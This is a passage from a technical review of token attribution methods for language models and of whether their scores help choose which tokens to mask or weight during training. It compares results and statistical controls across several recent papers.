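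To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5, and squaring them lowers the average to about 0.36 without changing their order. With the same $\pi$, all methods keep the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan then average the results over values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

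With this control, every established method beat random scores on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, for both Llama and a Mistral model of similar size. The gradient methods and Value Zeroing scored almost the same. On comprehensiveness, some methods did no better than random. Huang and Chan's own method had the best average for both models, with 0.919 for one and 0.520 for the other.

The 0.919 depends heavily on BoolQ, where all the scores were several times larger than on the other four datasets. Across those four, Value Zeroing has the best average and the paper's own method comes fourth, with small gaps between them. In the other case, random scores averaged 0.499, so the lead was already small.

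Huang and Chan's most important result for token selection is that most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. A masking program usually selects a much smaller fraction of tokens. They don't know whether the top of the rankings is wrong or the models need more context to do the task. The zero vectors may also contribute to the result. The result seems to conflict with the finding that RoBERTa's rankings were best for the top fifth, but only that experiment retrained the model on masked text.

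Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, also use zero vectors, but they hide a fixed number of top tokens, so the amount of text is the same for every method. Their own method, LTP, traces the vector for the answer token backwards through the network, with simplified rules for the non-linear parts, and takes its dot product with each embedding. It needs only one forward and one backward pass. Their total score is the average probability of the right answer when only the top tokens remain, minus the average when the top tokens are gone. These are the results for the same Llama model:

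| Method | Facts (Known 1000) | Questions about a text (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP (their own) | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain gradients did worse than random on two of the three datasets. Integrated gradients did much better, but average attention, which needs no gradients, beat them on all three. The comparison includes no leave-one-out or LIME scores for input tokens, so it doesn't show whether LTP is better than hiding tokens directly.

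LTP explains the logit, and Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore misses parts of the model that work by suppressing rival answers.

HETA had by far the largest lead in its own paper. On a test of long-range connections in text, using the model GPT-J, Pramanik and colleagues report a Soft-NC of 10.3 for HETA, 1.87 for integrated gradients and 1.42 for ContextCite, the LIME-type method. The comparison doesn't control for how much text each method removes, so part of the lead may come from the size of HETA's scores. Some of the other methods also have negative results, which are impossible under the formulas above, so Pramanik and colleagues must have used a different version of the measure.

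With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the order of the two older methods reversed, with a Soft-NC of 1.17 for ContextCite and 0.13 for integrated gradients. The order also reversed on the other two datasets. But integrated gradients scored exactly 0.13 on all three datasets, and three other methods also each had identical results across the datasets. Such a coincidence is unlikely, so the reversal may be an error in the table.

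Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid unnatural replacements altogether. Their score for prompt token $p_i$ compares the probability of the response *r* given the full prompt with its probability when that token is unknown:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(r \mid p_{i \to v})\; P(v \mid p_{\setminus i})}$$

Here $p_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token *v* in position *i*, and $P(v \mid p_{\setminus i})$ is the probability of *v* given the rest of the prompt. Next-token models predict each token only from the tokens before it, but Bayes' rule turns their predictions into this probability, so the method needs no second model like BERT. An exact calculation requires trying every token in the vocabulary at each position.

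Shilpika and colleagues regard the correctness of the score as built in, because it follows from the laws of probability. The formula is a precise definition, but it has the same limit as filling in words with BERT. The sum in the denominator includes the original token, so it is at least $P(p_i \mid p_{\setminus i})\,P(r \mid p)$, and therefore

$$A_i \leq -\log P(p_i \mid p_{\setminus i})$$

A token's score can't exceed its surprisal given the rest of the prompt, so a predictable token scores close to zero here too. The paper applies the method to eight models but only seven prompts, too few to rank it against other methods.

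### Whether the ranking of methods holds up

Pramanik et al. and Jantsch et al. each rank their own method first on every dataset in these comparisons. Huang and Chan's method comes first on only one of two measures. Researchers choose the test, the settings of the rival methods and often the data, so these results need independent confirmation. The rankings of the older methods are more informative, because the researchers had little reason to favour one over another.

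The ranking of integrated gradients and plain gradients varies between tests. Integrated gradients were far ahead in Jantsch and colleagues' test and about level with plain gradients in Huang and Chan's, though both tests used the same Llama model and included IMDb film reviews. On bAbI-2 with RoBERTa, the gradient norm led integrated gradients by 57.8% to 42.0% in Recursive ROAR. After masked fine-tuning, the two were level when integrated gradients were taken as absolute values, and integrated gradients led clearly when they kept their sign.

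The ranking of perturbation scores also varies between tests. Leave-one-out did much better than the gradient methods on SST-2 after masked fine-tuning, but only matched signed integrated gradients on bAbI-2. Value Zeroing did about as well as gradients in Huang and Chan's sufficiency test. Perturbation scores have the clearest advantage when the model has been trained to handle masked inputs and the test uses the same mask.

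LIME is missing from nearly all of these comparisons. Pham and colleagues included it in their retraining tests, but Madsen and colleagues (2021) chose methods fast enough to run on every text, which retraining requires. The computing time that keeps LIME out of these tests would also be an obstacle to using it in training.

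## What must hold for a score to guide selection

A score that passes a faithfulness test describes what a model depends on. A developer who wants to go from "this token scores high" to "so treat it specially in training" needs five premises:

1. The score tracks what the scoring model's output depends on.
2. That dependence marks something the model in training should learn from, or should avoid.
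3. Tokens that score high one at a time also make a good set.
4. The ranking survives its conversion into a mask.
5. The gain is larger than random selection or a cheaper score would give.

Scores may still help when one of these is false, but then the argument doesn't explain why.

The obvious objection to the first premise is that a good faithfulness result on someone else's model is weak support. *XU-RS* (2026), a paper on explaining how uncertain a language model is, has a simple test that developers can run on their own model. Set the embedding of the top-scoring token to zero and measure the change in the output, $D_{\text{top}}$. Then do the same for 20 tokens drawn at random and subtract their average:

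$$A = D_{\text{top}} - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{b=1}^{20} D_{j_b}$$

Only tokens with a letter or digit are eligible, so the top token can't rank first just because the others were commas. The test covers one token per text, so a developer who plans to mask 15% of the tokens should test the full 15%.

### One high score, opposite actions

Researchers have done opposite things with high-scoring tokens, which is the objection to the second premise. *Typhoon* hides high-scoring tokens more often, so that the model has to predict them. *Train No Evil* (2020) describes the same treatment for words that settle a classifier's decision. *SemMask* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the highest-scoring tokens visible as context and hides the rest. *Learning to Focus* removes tokens as misleading. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) leaves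 the whole text in place but trains only on high-scoring stretches. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) gives the top 40% of response tokens 1.5 times the normal weight in reinforcement learning.

The scores differ across these papers, but a high score in any of them is not enough to determine whether training should hide a token or leave it visible. If "Paris" helps a model restore "France" later in the text, hiding "Paris" makes the exercise harder, and the model could learn more from either the harder or the easier version.

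Chen and colleagues even use one score in two opposing ways. They train diffusion language models and want them to write content words first. Their score uses the loss gradient to estimate how much masking the token would hurt the prediction of other hidden tokens. (Elsewhere the paper calls it a gradient norm, which would have no sign.) High-scoring tokens stay visible, so the model predicts them less often. When one does end up hidden, its loss has the weight

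$$\Omega_i = 1 + 10\,e^{2S_i}$$

where $S_i$ is the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight is 11 for the lowest-scoring token and about 75 for the highest.

A high score may also just mean that a token is hard to predict. The token types that *Typhoon* masks most include "neill", "anatolia" and "dieter", and those it masks least include "transfer" and "combined". Rare names are hard to guess from context, but practising them probably does little to help a model detect paraphrases.

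What would answer this objection is evidence about the training goal from outside the score. *Learning to Focus* looks only at questions that its student model gets wrong and its teacher gets right, and it flags a token as misleading only if both models answer correctly without it. Wang and colleagues add a criterion of their own, the consistency of a segment's integrated-gradients scores:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_i \text{IG}_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\text{IG}_i\right|}$$

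Scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a segment a consistency of 1, while scores of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 give it 0.33. The method drops segments with a consistency above 0.8, even if their scores are large, on the theory that segments whose scores mostly share a sign are often superficial explanation, while those with mixed signs reflect real exploration.

The most direct approach is to score a token by the effect of training on it. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two gradients with respect to the model's parameters, one for the loss on a single response token and one for the loss on separate validation data. If they point the same way, a training step on that token should lower the validation loss. The method then passes this value back to prompt tokens in proportion to the attention they receive. Attention alone was almost no help in finding the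 valuable prompt tokens. Its rank correlation with the reference scores was −0.05, while attention times the validation signal reached 0.91. The reference scores also contain the validation signal, which put attention alone at a disadvantage.

### Good tokens can make a bad set

The top *k* tokens may be redundant. Suppose either "great" or "liked" is enough for an output of 1, so each has a Shapley value of ½, and a third word independently adds 0.4. Keeping only the top two, "great" and "liked", gives an output of 1, while keeping "great" and the third word gives 1.4. Leave-one-out instead undervalues the redundant words, scoring both at zero because removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

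*Train No Evil* works around the second problem by building up the text word by word and marking a word as important if adding it brings the classifier's confidence close to its confidence for the full text. It removes each important word before continuing, so "liked" can still qualify after "great" has.

High-scoring tokens also tend to cluster. Chen and colleagues therefore require a minimum distance between the tokens they keep visible. For one of their models, the generated sentences had a perplexity of 22.5 with this rule and 36.4 without it. With their settings, the rule has an effect only when at least half of the text is hidden, and it can't detect two redundant words that are far apart.

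The effect of removing flagged tokens can also depend on whether they are removed together. When *Learning to Focus* removed all of them at once, a small Llama model solved 34.2% of a set of maths problems, against 34.0% with no removal. Removing one contiguous span at a time gave 37.4%. The paper's explanation is that removing all the flagged tokens breaks up the sentences. But each span also yields its own training example, so some of the gain may come from extra data.

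A token's value also depends on which other tokens remain. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a prompt contains the fact $x = 3$, which matters if the model trains on the step $x^2 = 9$ and much less if it trains on $2y = 10$. A ranking computed on the full text can therefore be wrong for the shortened text. Suppose prompt token A gets a score of 3 from one response token and 0 from another, while prompt token B gets 1 from each. A has the higher total, 3 to 2, but if the first response token is dropped from the loss, B has the higher total, 1 to 0.

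Their method picks the best prompt tokens for the current response tokens, then the best response tokens for those prompt tokens, and repeats this four times. Its lead over choosing the two sides separately grew from 0.34 to 1.66 percentage points on a maths test as the share of tokens kept fell from 90% to 50%. Each result came from a single run, and the full method's results varied by about half a point between seeds, so only the larger lead is much evidence of a real difference. The method also has no term for overlap within the prompt, so two prompt tokens with the same information both score high.

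### Learning the whole mask at once

A more thorough answer is to judge whole masks. Barkan, Toib and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning*, train a second network that gives all the tokens of a text their scores together. A score $a_i$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the token's embedding $e_i$ remains and how much of the mask's embedding $m$ replaces it:

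$$\tilde e_i = a_i\, e_i + (1 - a_i)\, m$$

The network's loss has three parts. The first keeps the model's prediction on the masked text close to its original prediction. The second makes the prediction on the inversely masked text, with $1 - a_i$ in place of $a_i$, differ from the original. The third keeps the scores small. In the review with "great" and "liked", a mask that keeps only "great" satisfies the first and third parts, but the inverse text still contains "liked" and gets the same prediction. The second part therefore favors a mask that includes both words, and the weights of the three parts determine whether the network learns that mask or the smaller one.

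Barkan and colleagues use this to explain text classifiers whose parameters stay fixed, not to choose training tokens. Once trained, the network needs only one forward pass per text, which would be fast enough for a training corpus. But their best results come from tuning the network further on each text. Without that tuning, it scored better than integrated gradients on comprehensiveness with RoBERTa for two of four datasets and worse for the other two.

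Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn an ordering that should work for every budget. At each step, the method draws a random budget *k* and turns the scores into a soft mask

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

where $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the sum come out right. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss under that mask. Because the ordering is the same for all budgets, the best 10 items are always among the best 20. This is convenient, but it rules out cases where the best pair doesn't contain the best single item.

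Arora and colleagues point out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover their own method, because it optimises the task directly. They apply the method to parts of fixed models, such as attention heads, neurons and weights, not to selecting training text. It learns one set of scores from many inputs, whereas each training text has different tokens and would need its own scores.

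Both methods score a mask by its effect on a fixed model's output. A loss for choosing training tokens would instead have to measure how good a model is after training on the selected tokens. Each exact measurement takes a training run, so Wu and colleagues use a gradient estimate.

### From scores to a mask

A program can turn the same scores into quite different masks. Take "the plot was painfully dull", with made-up scores of 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4, and suppose that the program should select two of the five tokens. The table gives each token's chance of selection:

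| Rule | the (0) | plot (2) | was (1) | painfully (3) | dull (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold: score of 2 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In proportion to the score | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Top 2 after adding noise, strength 1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Top 2 after adding noise, strength 10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| *Typhoon*'s rule | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
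| Random | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Top-*k* always selects the same tokens, so the model never trains on the others. A fixed threshold lets the number of selected tokens vary. It selects three here, but would select none if all the scores were a tenth as large. Wang and colleagues use a relative threshold, taking the highest-scoring segments until they account for 70% of the total score. In the example, this selects "dull" and "painfully", which have 7 of the 10 points.

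Sampling in proportion to score gives every token with a positive score a chance of being selected. The noise rows add a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score before taking the top two. At strength λ, the chance that a token comes first is proportional to $e^{s_i/\lambda}$, so weak noise approaches top-*k* and strong noise approaches random selection. *DATE-LM* (2025), which tests scores for whole documents, found that very high or low noise could determine whether a method beat random selection.

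*Typhoon*'s rule rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, compresses them to between 0.6 and 1, and multiplies them by whatever constant meets the budget. This preserves the ranking, but "dull" is less than twice as likely to be masked as "the". In the real experiment, with a budget of 30%, the masking probabilities had a standard deviation of only 0.017. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from random masking, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical, was 0.0007 per token.

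An outlier makes this worse. If "dull" scored 40 instead of 4, the other four probabilities would all lie between 0.35 and 0.37. Computing the final probabilities before training and comparing them with random masking can show whether a ranking has been lost this way. A wide spread doesn't prove a benefit, though, since *Typhoon*'s results stayed flat when the band became much wider.

### Frozen and updated scores

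Chen and colleagues compute all scores with the original model before training and keep them fixed. Frozen scores are easy to inspect and test in advance, and two training runs can share them, but they describe a model that training soon replaces. Wu and colleagues also freeze their scores, but they compute them with a copy of the model after a short warm-up, then start the real training from the original. Scoring without the warm-up lowered their average result by 1.45 points in a single run, so it can matter which version of the model produces the scores.

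*Typhoon* updates its scores during training with a running average:

$$w_v \leftarrow 0.2\,w_v + 0.8\,\hat w_v$$

Here $\hat w_v$ is the new estimate for token type *v*, from the current batch. After two more updates, an old score counts for only 4% of the average, so the averaging does little to smooth out noise. Because the score belongs to a type, "leaf" has the same score in every text, which discards the context that made the score informative.

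Updated scores can also create a feedback loop, because they determine the mask, which affects what the model learns and therefore the next scores. A simple check for either approach is to recompute the scores halfway through training and count how many of the selected tokens would still be selected. If few would, frozen scores are out of date.

### The controls a convincing study needs

Random masking is a weaker opponent than it seems. According to *Challenging Decoder helps in Masked Auto-Encoder Pre-training for Dense Passage Retrieval* (2023), 40% of the tokens that BERT's random masking selects are punctuation or very common words such as "the". Any method that avoids these might do better, without gradients. *InforMask* (2022), for example, uses a measure of how informative words are that takes one pass over the data before training, after which masking is as fast as at random. To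 show that an importance score adds something, a study needs these controls:

- Random masks of equal size. *Learning to Focus* masks the same number of random tokens in each text, which is right. Wang and colleagues compare their segments with a random third of all segments. Their own selection was also about a third of the segments, but it held 45% of the tokens, because high-scoring segments are longer. The control therefore probably trained on less text.
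- Masks matched for word frequency and surprisal. Sort the tokens into groups with similar frequency and surprisal, and for each selected token pick a random one from its group. If the matched mask works equally well, the score was only an expensive way to find rare or unexpected words. Chen and colleagues compare their method with choosing rare words and with choosing nouns, verbs and adjectives. These are useful rivals, but they aren't matched.
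- Several random seeds. *Typhoon* estimates that detecting a one-point difference takes about four seeds on one of its tasks and about 30 on the other, even when the methods share seeds. In *Difference-Masking* (2023), random token masking scored 63.7 on one task with a standard deviation of 2.0. At that level of noise, a one-point difference would take around 60 unpaired runs of each method.
- Equal compute. *Typhoon* makes each masked-training step 28 to 38% slower. Wu and colleagues' selection shortens the final training from 2.29 to 2.14 GPU-hours but takes 1.45 hours to prepare, so the total is 57% higher than for ordinary training. The random control should get that extra time as additional training. It also matters how a study measures cost. For one model, Chen and colleagues' scoring took under 2% as long as the training, but by their own count it took 22% as many arithmetic operations.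 The training simply used the hardware much less efficiently.

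## Masking to concentrate training on informative tokens

Random masking is as likely to hide "the" as "tedious". A model can usually guess "the" from the surrounding words, so much of its training goes into words it already predicts well. Several methods use importance scores to focus training on more informative words. They differ in how they identify those words and in whether they mask them or leave them visible.

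### Words that settle a classifier's decision

*Train No Evil* adds a stage of masked language modelling between BERT's general pre-training and its fine-tuning for a task. This stage uses unlabelled text from a similar domain, such as Amazon product reviews for a film review classifier, and masks the words that would determine the classifier's decision.

To find such words, a classifier first reads labelled texts that grow one word at a time. Each new word $w_i$ gets the score

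$$S(w_i) = P(y \mid s) - P(y \mid s'\,w_i)$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $s$ the full text and $s'$ the words kept so far. A word counts as important if its score is below 0.05, so a low score means high importance here. Suppose "the plot is dull and slow" has a 0.97 probability of being negative. If "the plot is" gives 0.55 and adding "dull" raises this to 0.94, "dull" scores 0.03 and counts as important. The method then removes it before reading on.

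The threshold can also pick the wrong word. If "dull" had raised the probability only to 0.90, its score would be 0.07, and the method would treat it as unimportant and leave it in the text. If "and" then raised the probability to 0.93, the method would mark "and" instead.

Only a few thousand texts have labels, so a second BERT model is trained on the marked words to predict which words to mark in the unlabelled reviews. In one example, the model trained on film reviews marked "nice", "fresh", "good" and "worth" in a restaurant review. Selecting the words took one to three hours in total.

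These are the accuracies with a fully trained BERT, averaged over ten seeds:

| Extra training | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Laptop reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.37 | 88.60 | 72.57 |
| Amazon text, random mask | 88.35 | 90.40 | 73.22 |
| Amazon text, selective mask | 89.51 | 91.56 | 74.15 |
| Yelp text, random mask | 87.20 | 90.70 | 73.73 |
| Yelp text, selective mask | 88.15 | 91.87 | 75.26 |

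Selective masking beat random masking by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points in all six comparisons. This is the best result for an importance score in masked language modelling, but the ten seeds apply only to the final fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much the masked training varies between runs. The program masks every word the second model marks, and the paper describes no step to mask the same number of words in the random control. The marked words are mostly sentiment words, so a ready-made list of sentiment words might have worked just as well.

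*Difference-Masking* compared several masks on two tasks that have nothing to do with sentiment. ACL-ARC asks why one paper cites another, and ChemProt asks what kind of biochemical interaction a text describes. The results are averages over five seeds:

| What the program masks | ACL-ARC | ChemProt |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 63.74 | 82.82 |
| Tokens with the least attention | 65.61 | 83.17 |
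| Tokens with the most attention | 66.30 | 83.53 |
| Tokens chosen by the *Train No Evil* method | 69.06 | 82.94 |
| Names of things (EntityBERT) | 71.09 | 82.04 |
| Words typical of the field (*Difference-Masking*) | 74.04 | 83.94 |

The *Train No Evil* method beats random masking by 5.3 points on ACL-ARC, a lead more than four times its standard error. Its 0.1-point lead on ChemProt is well within the noise.

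This may not have been the same method, however. In the formula in *Difference-Masking*, the chance of masking a word rises with the gap between the classifier's confidence in the full text and its confidence in the text so far, but in the original method a small gap marks an important word. If the code follows the formula, it mostly masks words near the beginning, before the classifier has read enough to decide, and the method that beat random masking by five points on ACL-ARC used the score in reverse.

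In the two attention rows, masking the most-attended tokens beat random masking on both tasks, but so did masking the least-attended tokens. A gain over random masking therefore doesn't show that the score found the informative tokens.

The winning method divides each word's frequency in the field by its frequency in general English, takes the 20 words with the highest ratios, and masks words whose BERT embeddings are close to any of them. It doesn't use labels or an importance score for a model's output. For ChemProt, the most frequently masked words included "inhibitor" and "antagonist", which are also label names, so restoring the masked words was already close to the final task.

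### A gradient score for each word type

*Typhoon* is the most careful test of gradient scores for masking. It also inserts a stage of masked training before fine-tuning, and it computes its scores during that stage from the derivative of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector of each token:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\text{onehot}_{i,\,t_i}} = e_{t_i} \cdot g_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the true token at position *i*, $e_{t_i}$ is its embedding and $g_i$ is the gradient at that position. For a visible token, the score is gradient × input. For a hidden token, the input holds the mask symbol instead, so the score estimates how the loss would change if a small amount of the true token's embedding were added at that position.

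From each batch, the program computes an estimate for every token type *v*:

$$\hat w_v = \underset{\text{visible}}{\text{mean}}(-s_i) + \underset{\text{hidden}}{\text{mean}}(s_i)$$

A visible token that helps the model restore others has a negative derivative, so the minus sign gives its type a high weight. The plus sign for hidden tokens is harder to justify. Leaking part of the answer should normally lower the loss, most of all for a token that the model can't guess, so adding the derivative would seem to lower the weight of hard tokens, even though the stated aim is to give more weight to types that the model restores badly. The researchers chose both signs by experiment and acknowledge that the choice needs a better justification.

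After the running average, the program rescales the weights to $\tilde w_v$, between 0 and 1, and turns them into masking probabilities:

$$\pi_v = \beta\,\big[(1-\delta) + \delta\,\tilde w_v\big], \qquad \sum_v f_v\,\pi_v = p$$

Here $f_v$ is the frequency of the type, *p* is the share of tokens to mask, and $\beta$ is a constant set to meet that share. With the default $\delta$ of 0.4 and *p* = 0.3, the masking probabilities in one run ranged from 0.221 for the word ending "ecure" to 0.369 for "neill".

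The experiment compared this mask with random masking and with whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together. It used two tasks: MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. With three sizes of BERT-type model and five seeds, this made 90 training runs. The table gives *Typhoon*'s lead over random masking, with 95% confidence intervals:

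| Model | MRPC (F1) | CoLA (Matthews correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 0.000 (−0.004 to 0.004) | 0.001 (−0.006 to 0.008) |
| DistilBERT | 0.003 (−0.001 to 0.007) | −0.003 (−0.018 to 0.012) |
| BERT-base | 0.002 (−0.004 to 0.007) | −0.003 (−0.018 to 0.012) |

Both measures have a maximum of 1, so 0.01 is one point. None of the twelve tests, including the comparisons with whole-word masking, found a significant difference.

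The researchers also tested for equivalence, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. On MRPC, all six comparisons showed that *Typhoon* was within one point of the other mask. On CoLA, only one of the six did, because results varied too much between seeds, so a benefit or harm of about a point remains possible. An earlier version of the project reported an advantage on MRPC from single runs, but it disappeared with more seeds. These results don't justify the extra 28 to 38% of time per training step.

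### Why the gradient mask made no difference

The researchers blame the calibration, which left the mask almost the same as a random one. To test this, they widened the band on BERT-base and MRPC, with three seeds for each setting:

| $\delta$ | Range of masking probabilities | Divergence from random | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.22 to 0.37 | 0.0007 | 0.905 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.0046 | 0.897 |
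| 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.59 | 0.012 | 0.903 |

If the compression had been the only problem, the wider bands should have helped, and they didn't. But even the widest band is a mild form of selection. Always masking the top 30% of tokens and never the rest would give a divergence of

$$0.3\,\ln\frac{1}{0.3} + 0.7\,\ln\frac{1}{0.7} \approx 0.61$$

which is about 50 times as much. The experiment is good evidence that tilting a random mask towards high-gradient types does nothing on MRPC. It leaves open what a strict selection would do.

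The scores may also have been too noisy to help. During the three passes through MRPC, the program processed 195,000 tokens of 11,563 types. Each type occurred 17 times on average, but a rare name occurred far less often. Since the running average does little smoothing, a rare name's score depends on one or two sentences.

The masked training was short and used only a few thousand sentences, so perhaps no mask could have changed the final model much. The comparison has no run without this stage, so it doesn't show how much the stage helped. In *Train No Evil*, which used far more text, the stage raised scores by up to three points.

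### Keeping high-gradient tokens visible

Chen and colleagues report much larger gains from using gradient scores in diffusion language models. At each generation step, these models keep their highest-confidence predictions, which tend to be function words and words next to finished text. Chen and colleagues want the models to generate content words first.

They mask random parts of each training answer and take the gradient $g_i$ of the loss at every token that is still visible. The score is the component of this gradient in the direction from the token's embedding $e_i$ to the embedding *m* of the mask symbol, so up to a scale factor it is

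$$g_i \cdot (m - e_i)$$

This is the Taylor estimate of the damage from masking the token, averaged over several random masks. For an answer of *L* tokens, each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a masking rate *t* between 0 and 1, which leaves about $(1-t)L$ tokens to keep.
2. Add a little random noise to the scores, so that the choice varies.
3. Go down the ranking and keep each token unless it is fewer than 4*t* positions (rounded down) from one already kept. Stop when there are enough.
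4. Mask the rest and train the model to restore them, with the highest-scoring token counting about seven times as much as the lowest.

Keeping content words visible would teach a model to write them first because of when it practises predicting them. Without the noise and the spacing rule, a token at the border of the top 10% stays visible unless *t* is above 0.9, so the model practises predicting it only when at least 90% of the answer is missing, much as it is when the model starts writing. It practises the low-scoring tokens with the content words already in place.

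Chen and colleagues compare the result with plain fine-tuning on the same data, which uses random masks:

| Test | LLaDA, plain | LLaDA, gradient mask | Dream, plain | Dream, gradient mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems (HumanEval) | 45.1% | 64.4% | 62.7% | 70.9% |
| Python problems (MBPP) | 44.1% | 45.2% | 54.4% | 55.7% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 70.1% | 73.2% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 31.9% | 32.0% | 39.7% | 39.6% |
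| Sentences from keywords (CommonGen), perplexity | 30.4 | 22.5 | 29.1 | 21.7 |

The model gained 19 points on HumanEval but only one on MBPP, which also consists of short Python problems. The paper reports no variation between training runs, so it's hard to know how much of either gain would recur.

To test the gradient score itself, Chen and colleagues replaced it with other ways of choosing which tokens to keep. They measured BLEU, the overlap with a reference text, on a story-writing task:

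| Model | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.388 | 0.403 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.335 | 0.409 |
| Keep random tokens | 0.367 | 0.394 |
| Keep rare words | 0.353 | 0.392 |
| Keep nouns, verbs and adjectives | 0.364 | 0.415 |
| Keep the lowest gradient scores | 0.211 | 0.251 |
| Keep the highest gradient scores | 0.392 | 0.461 |

The gradient score beat every alternative on both models, and reversing it was harmful. This is the strongest evidence that a gradient ranking is useful for training beyond picking out rare words or parts of speech. But on LLaDA, its advantage over plain fine-tuning came almost entirely from avoiding the damage plain fine-tuning did, because BLEU was hardly higher than before any fine-tuning.

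The spacing rule seems to matter at least as much as the score. On CommonGen, the method without the rule had a perplexity of 36.4 for LLaDA and 34.1 for Dream, both worse than plain fine-tuning. Gradient scores and loss weights therefore made results worse on this task unless the kept tokens were spread out. Chen and colleagues did not report results for random tokens with the spacing rule on CommonGen, so the rule may account for much of the gain. They also never tested the method without the loss weights, which could explain part of the improvement on any of the tests.

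### Hiding what the model seems to ignore

Saliency guided training also leaves the high-gradient words in place, but for a different purpose. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, wanted classifiers with clearer gradient scores. At each step their program hides the *k* features with the lowest gradients and adds a penalty if the output changes:

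$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the input with those features hidden. In text, the program replaces each low-scoring word with the last high-scoring word before it. If "tedious", "weak" and "plot" score high, "tedious film with a weak plot" becomes "tedious tedious tedious tedious weak plot".

The training improved the scores' results on deletion tests with film reviews. For plain gradients, comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240 and sufficiency, where lower is better, improved from 0.042 to 0.013. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.117 to 0.126. Sufficiency there improved from 0.420 to 0.387, but the words with the highest gradients still did worse than random words, which got 0.366.

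The penalty changes the model to fit the scores, because it trains the model to do without any word that has a small gradient, even if the gradient is small only because of saturation or redundancy. For the classifier that needs either "great" or "liked", the program could mask both words and then penalise the model for changing its answer.

The text experiments lack a control that hides random words and applies the same penalty. This matters because Madsen and colleagues later made a model suitable for deletion tests by hiding random tokens during fine-tuning. The method also needed twice the memory on a set of small photographs, and each pass through the data took about 75 seconds instead of 24.

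### Choosing which tokens update the model

Token selection can also save memory. During training, a program stores intermediate results for every token to compute the gradient later, and these often take more memory than the model. *TOKENSEEK* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps them for only 10% of the tokens. The model still processes the whole text, so the other tokens remain as context, but the program computes no gradients through them.

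The score of token *j* combines the attention it receives with a gradient:

$$I_j = \alpha \log \sum_i A_{ij} + \beta\,\text{Norm}\Big(\sum_k G_{jk}\Big)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, and $G_{jk}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to component *k* of token *j*'s vector near the end of the network. The second part of the formula adds signed values, which can cancel, although Zeng and colleagues describe it as a sum of magnitudes.

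They combined the method with QLoRA, which compresses the model and trains only small added matrices. The accuracies are averages over five benchmarks, and the memory figures are percentages of the peak for ordinary full fine-tuning:

| Model | All tokens | Random 10% | Selected 10% | Memory, all tokens | Memory, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 47.66 | 46.34 | 48.45 | 45.6% | 13.4% |
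| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 52.13 | 49.22 | 52.61 | 34.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60.39 | 59.31 | 60.42 | 26.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 62.55 | 60.87 | 62.14 | 46.5% | 12.4% |

Peak memory for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 38.8 GiB with full fine-tuning to 5.5 GiB. Random selection saves exactly as much memory, so the scores matter only for accuracy. Training took 11 to 15% longer than with all tokens.

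Training on the selected tokens beat training on random ones for every model, but the 1-billion-parameter Llama's 3.4-point lead comes almost entirely from one benchmark, a part of MMLU, where it scored 58.0 with selected tokens and 41.8 with random ones. Its lead on the other four benchmarks averages 0.2 points. That part of MMLU is also a strange measure for this model, which scored 57.5 on it after full fine-tuning but only 26.1%, close to guessing, on a four-option test of common sense. The smallest model's lead is more convincing because it comes from three of the other benchmarks.

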